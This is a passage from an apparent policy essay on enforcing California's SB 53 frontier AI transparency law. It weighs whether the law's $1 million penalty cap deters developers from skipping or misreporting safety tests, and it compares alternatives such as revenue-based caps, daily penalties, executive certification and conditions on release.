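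The usual explanation is that investors and customers punish a company that has cheated them, but not one that has harmed strangers. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers, so skipping a safety test resembles polluting. Making a false statement about the test is closer to publishing false accounts, because investors may wonder what else the company has lied about. A false statement would be riskier still for a developer preparing to sell shares to the public, since investors can sue if the offering documents contain a materially false statement. The evidence from 2026 is thin. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation more than 50% above its last one, but investors might have offered even more without the attack, and nobody had yet proved that the company lied.

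OpenAI's reported revenue also kept growing after the attack, which suggests that few customers left. Most people may never learn what a framework contains. Shen and colleagues cite research finding that most people consider the information in mandatory disclosures neither understandable nor useful. A bank or hospital that gives an AI agent access to its systems has more reason to care, and one large contract could be worth more than SB 53's maximum penalty. Such a customer would probably react more to a court's finding that the company lied than to an allegation.

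**Other laws.** A framework or transparency report is a public statement, so any attorney general can compare it with what the company did. The remedies in California's frontier AI act add to those under other California laws, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, though it makes the point while discussing whistleblowers' lawsuits. Florida's case over ChatGPT shows how much wider other laws can be. Its ten counts include consumer protection and negligence claims, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction and the surrender of profits (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

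SB 53 adds to a company's exposure under other laws, such as those against fraud, even if the attorney general never uses the act's own penalty section. Without the act, a cautious company could avoid a fraud claim by saying nothing about its safety tests. The act requires it to publish a framework and report on its assessments, and false statements in either could lead to a claim. This is probably the best reply to critics of the $1 million limit, but it hardly applies to a company that skips a test and admits it, or that fails to report an incident but never denies it happened.

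### Stronger penalties and their drawbacks

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". People who agree can try to fix the penalties or change the duties, and the proposals below do some of each.

A state could tie the limit to revenue. In the worked example, a single penalty would have to exceed $15.4 million, about 0.04% of the company's yearly revenue, to deter a short delay, so a limit far below the European Union's 3% could be enough. ZwillGen describes the penalties in the vetoed SB 1047 as a percentage of computing cost instead. The bill set the limit for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, so a $500 million training run would have meant a maximum of $50 million. That base reflects how much the company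 has invested in the model, but it is a poor measure of danger if training becomes cheaper, and companies would dispute the figure.

A higher maximum penalty for breaking a framework could also backfire, because the obvious response to a $50 million penalty is to promise less. Zhu's findings suggest that developers would need little encouragement to do so. Legislators could prevent this by raising the maximum only for false statements and unreported incidents, since a company cannot escape liability for those by rewriting its framework. They could also set minimum content for frameworks, but then they would be choosing safety standards themselves, which California's legislature decided not to do.

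Another approach is to keep the $1 million maximum but apply it per victim. On 10 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 2, under which a social media company that negligently harms children can owe up to $1 million per child (Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026)). A company that harmed 100 children could owe up to $100 million. This shows that California's legislature is willing to let a penalty grow with the harm. Counting victims would help little under SB 53, though, because the aim is to catch a skipped test before anyone is hurt.

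Legislators could charge by the day for a violation that continues until the company fixes it, such as a missing framework or monitoring that has stopped working. At $1 million a day and an even chance of a penalty, the developer in the example would start to lose money on the sixteenth day. Unlike a single penalty, a daily one would also give the developer a reason to fix the problem quickly. A daily penalty is harder to apply to a false statement in an interview, because it is unclear when that violation ends. A company could also owe an enormous amount before it knew that anything was wrong, so legislators might start the count when the company discovers the problem or receives a notice. If the rate is too low, a large developer could treat the penalty as a routine expense, as it could with the $1,000 a day that New York and Illinois charge for failing to register.

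A law could require the head of an AI developer to certify that the company ran the tests it reported and followed its framework. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires the chief executives of public companies to certify their financial reports, and someone who willfully certifies a false report can go to prison. A similar rule for AI developers would create a personal risk for the people who decide on release dates, however much the company is worth. It would also make executives ask for proof before signing, and those records would help investigators.

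However, it is difficult to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley certification rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his subordinates had admitted to fraud. Executives might also protect themselves by approving only vague frameworks. Attorneys general can sometimes take executives to court without a new rule. Florida has named Sam Altman personally in its lawsuit, but no court has decided whether he is liable.

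A state could bar a developer from releasing a model until it had published the required documents or completed the tests it promised. The developer would then gain nothing by skipping them, so the size of the penalty would matter much less. New York's registration requirement is a mild version of this.

The main objection is that rules about what a company must do before release can quickly become outdated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A state that had to judge the tests would also need experts it does not have, and every week its staff spent deciding would cost the developer money. A condition on release also would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack,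 which happened during an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not yet released.

A narrower condition would avoid most of these problems. Before each release, the developer would file a dated statement, signed by an executive, that lists every test its framework requires, who ran it and when it finished. The state would not approve the model or judge the results. An official could check in an hour whether the statement was complete, and a company that had skipped a test would have to delay the release, openly change its framework or lie in writing about a specific test. Legislatures would still have to pass this condition, and CSIS found that the bills with the most demanding requirements for developers were the ones that failed.
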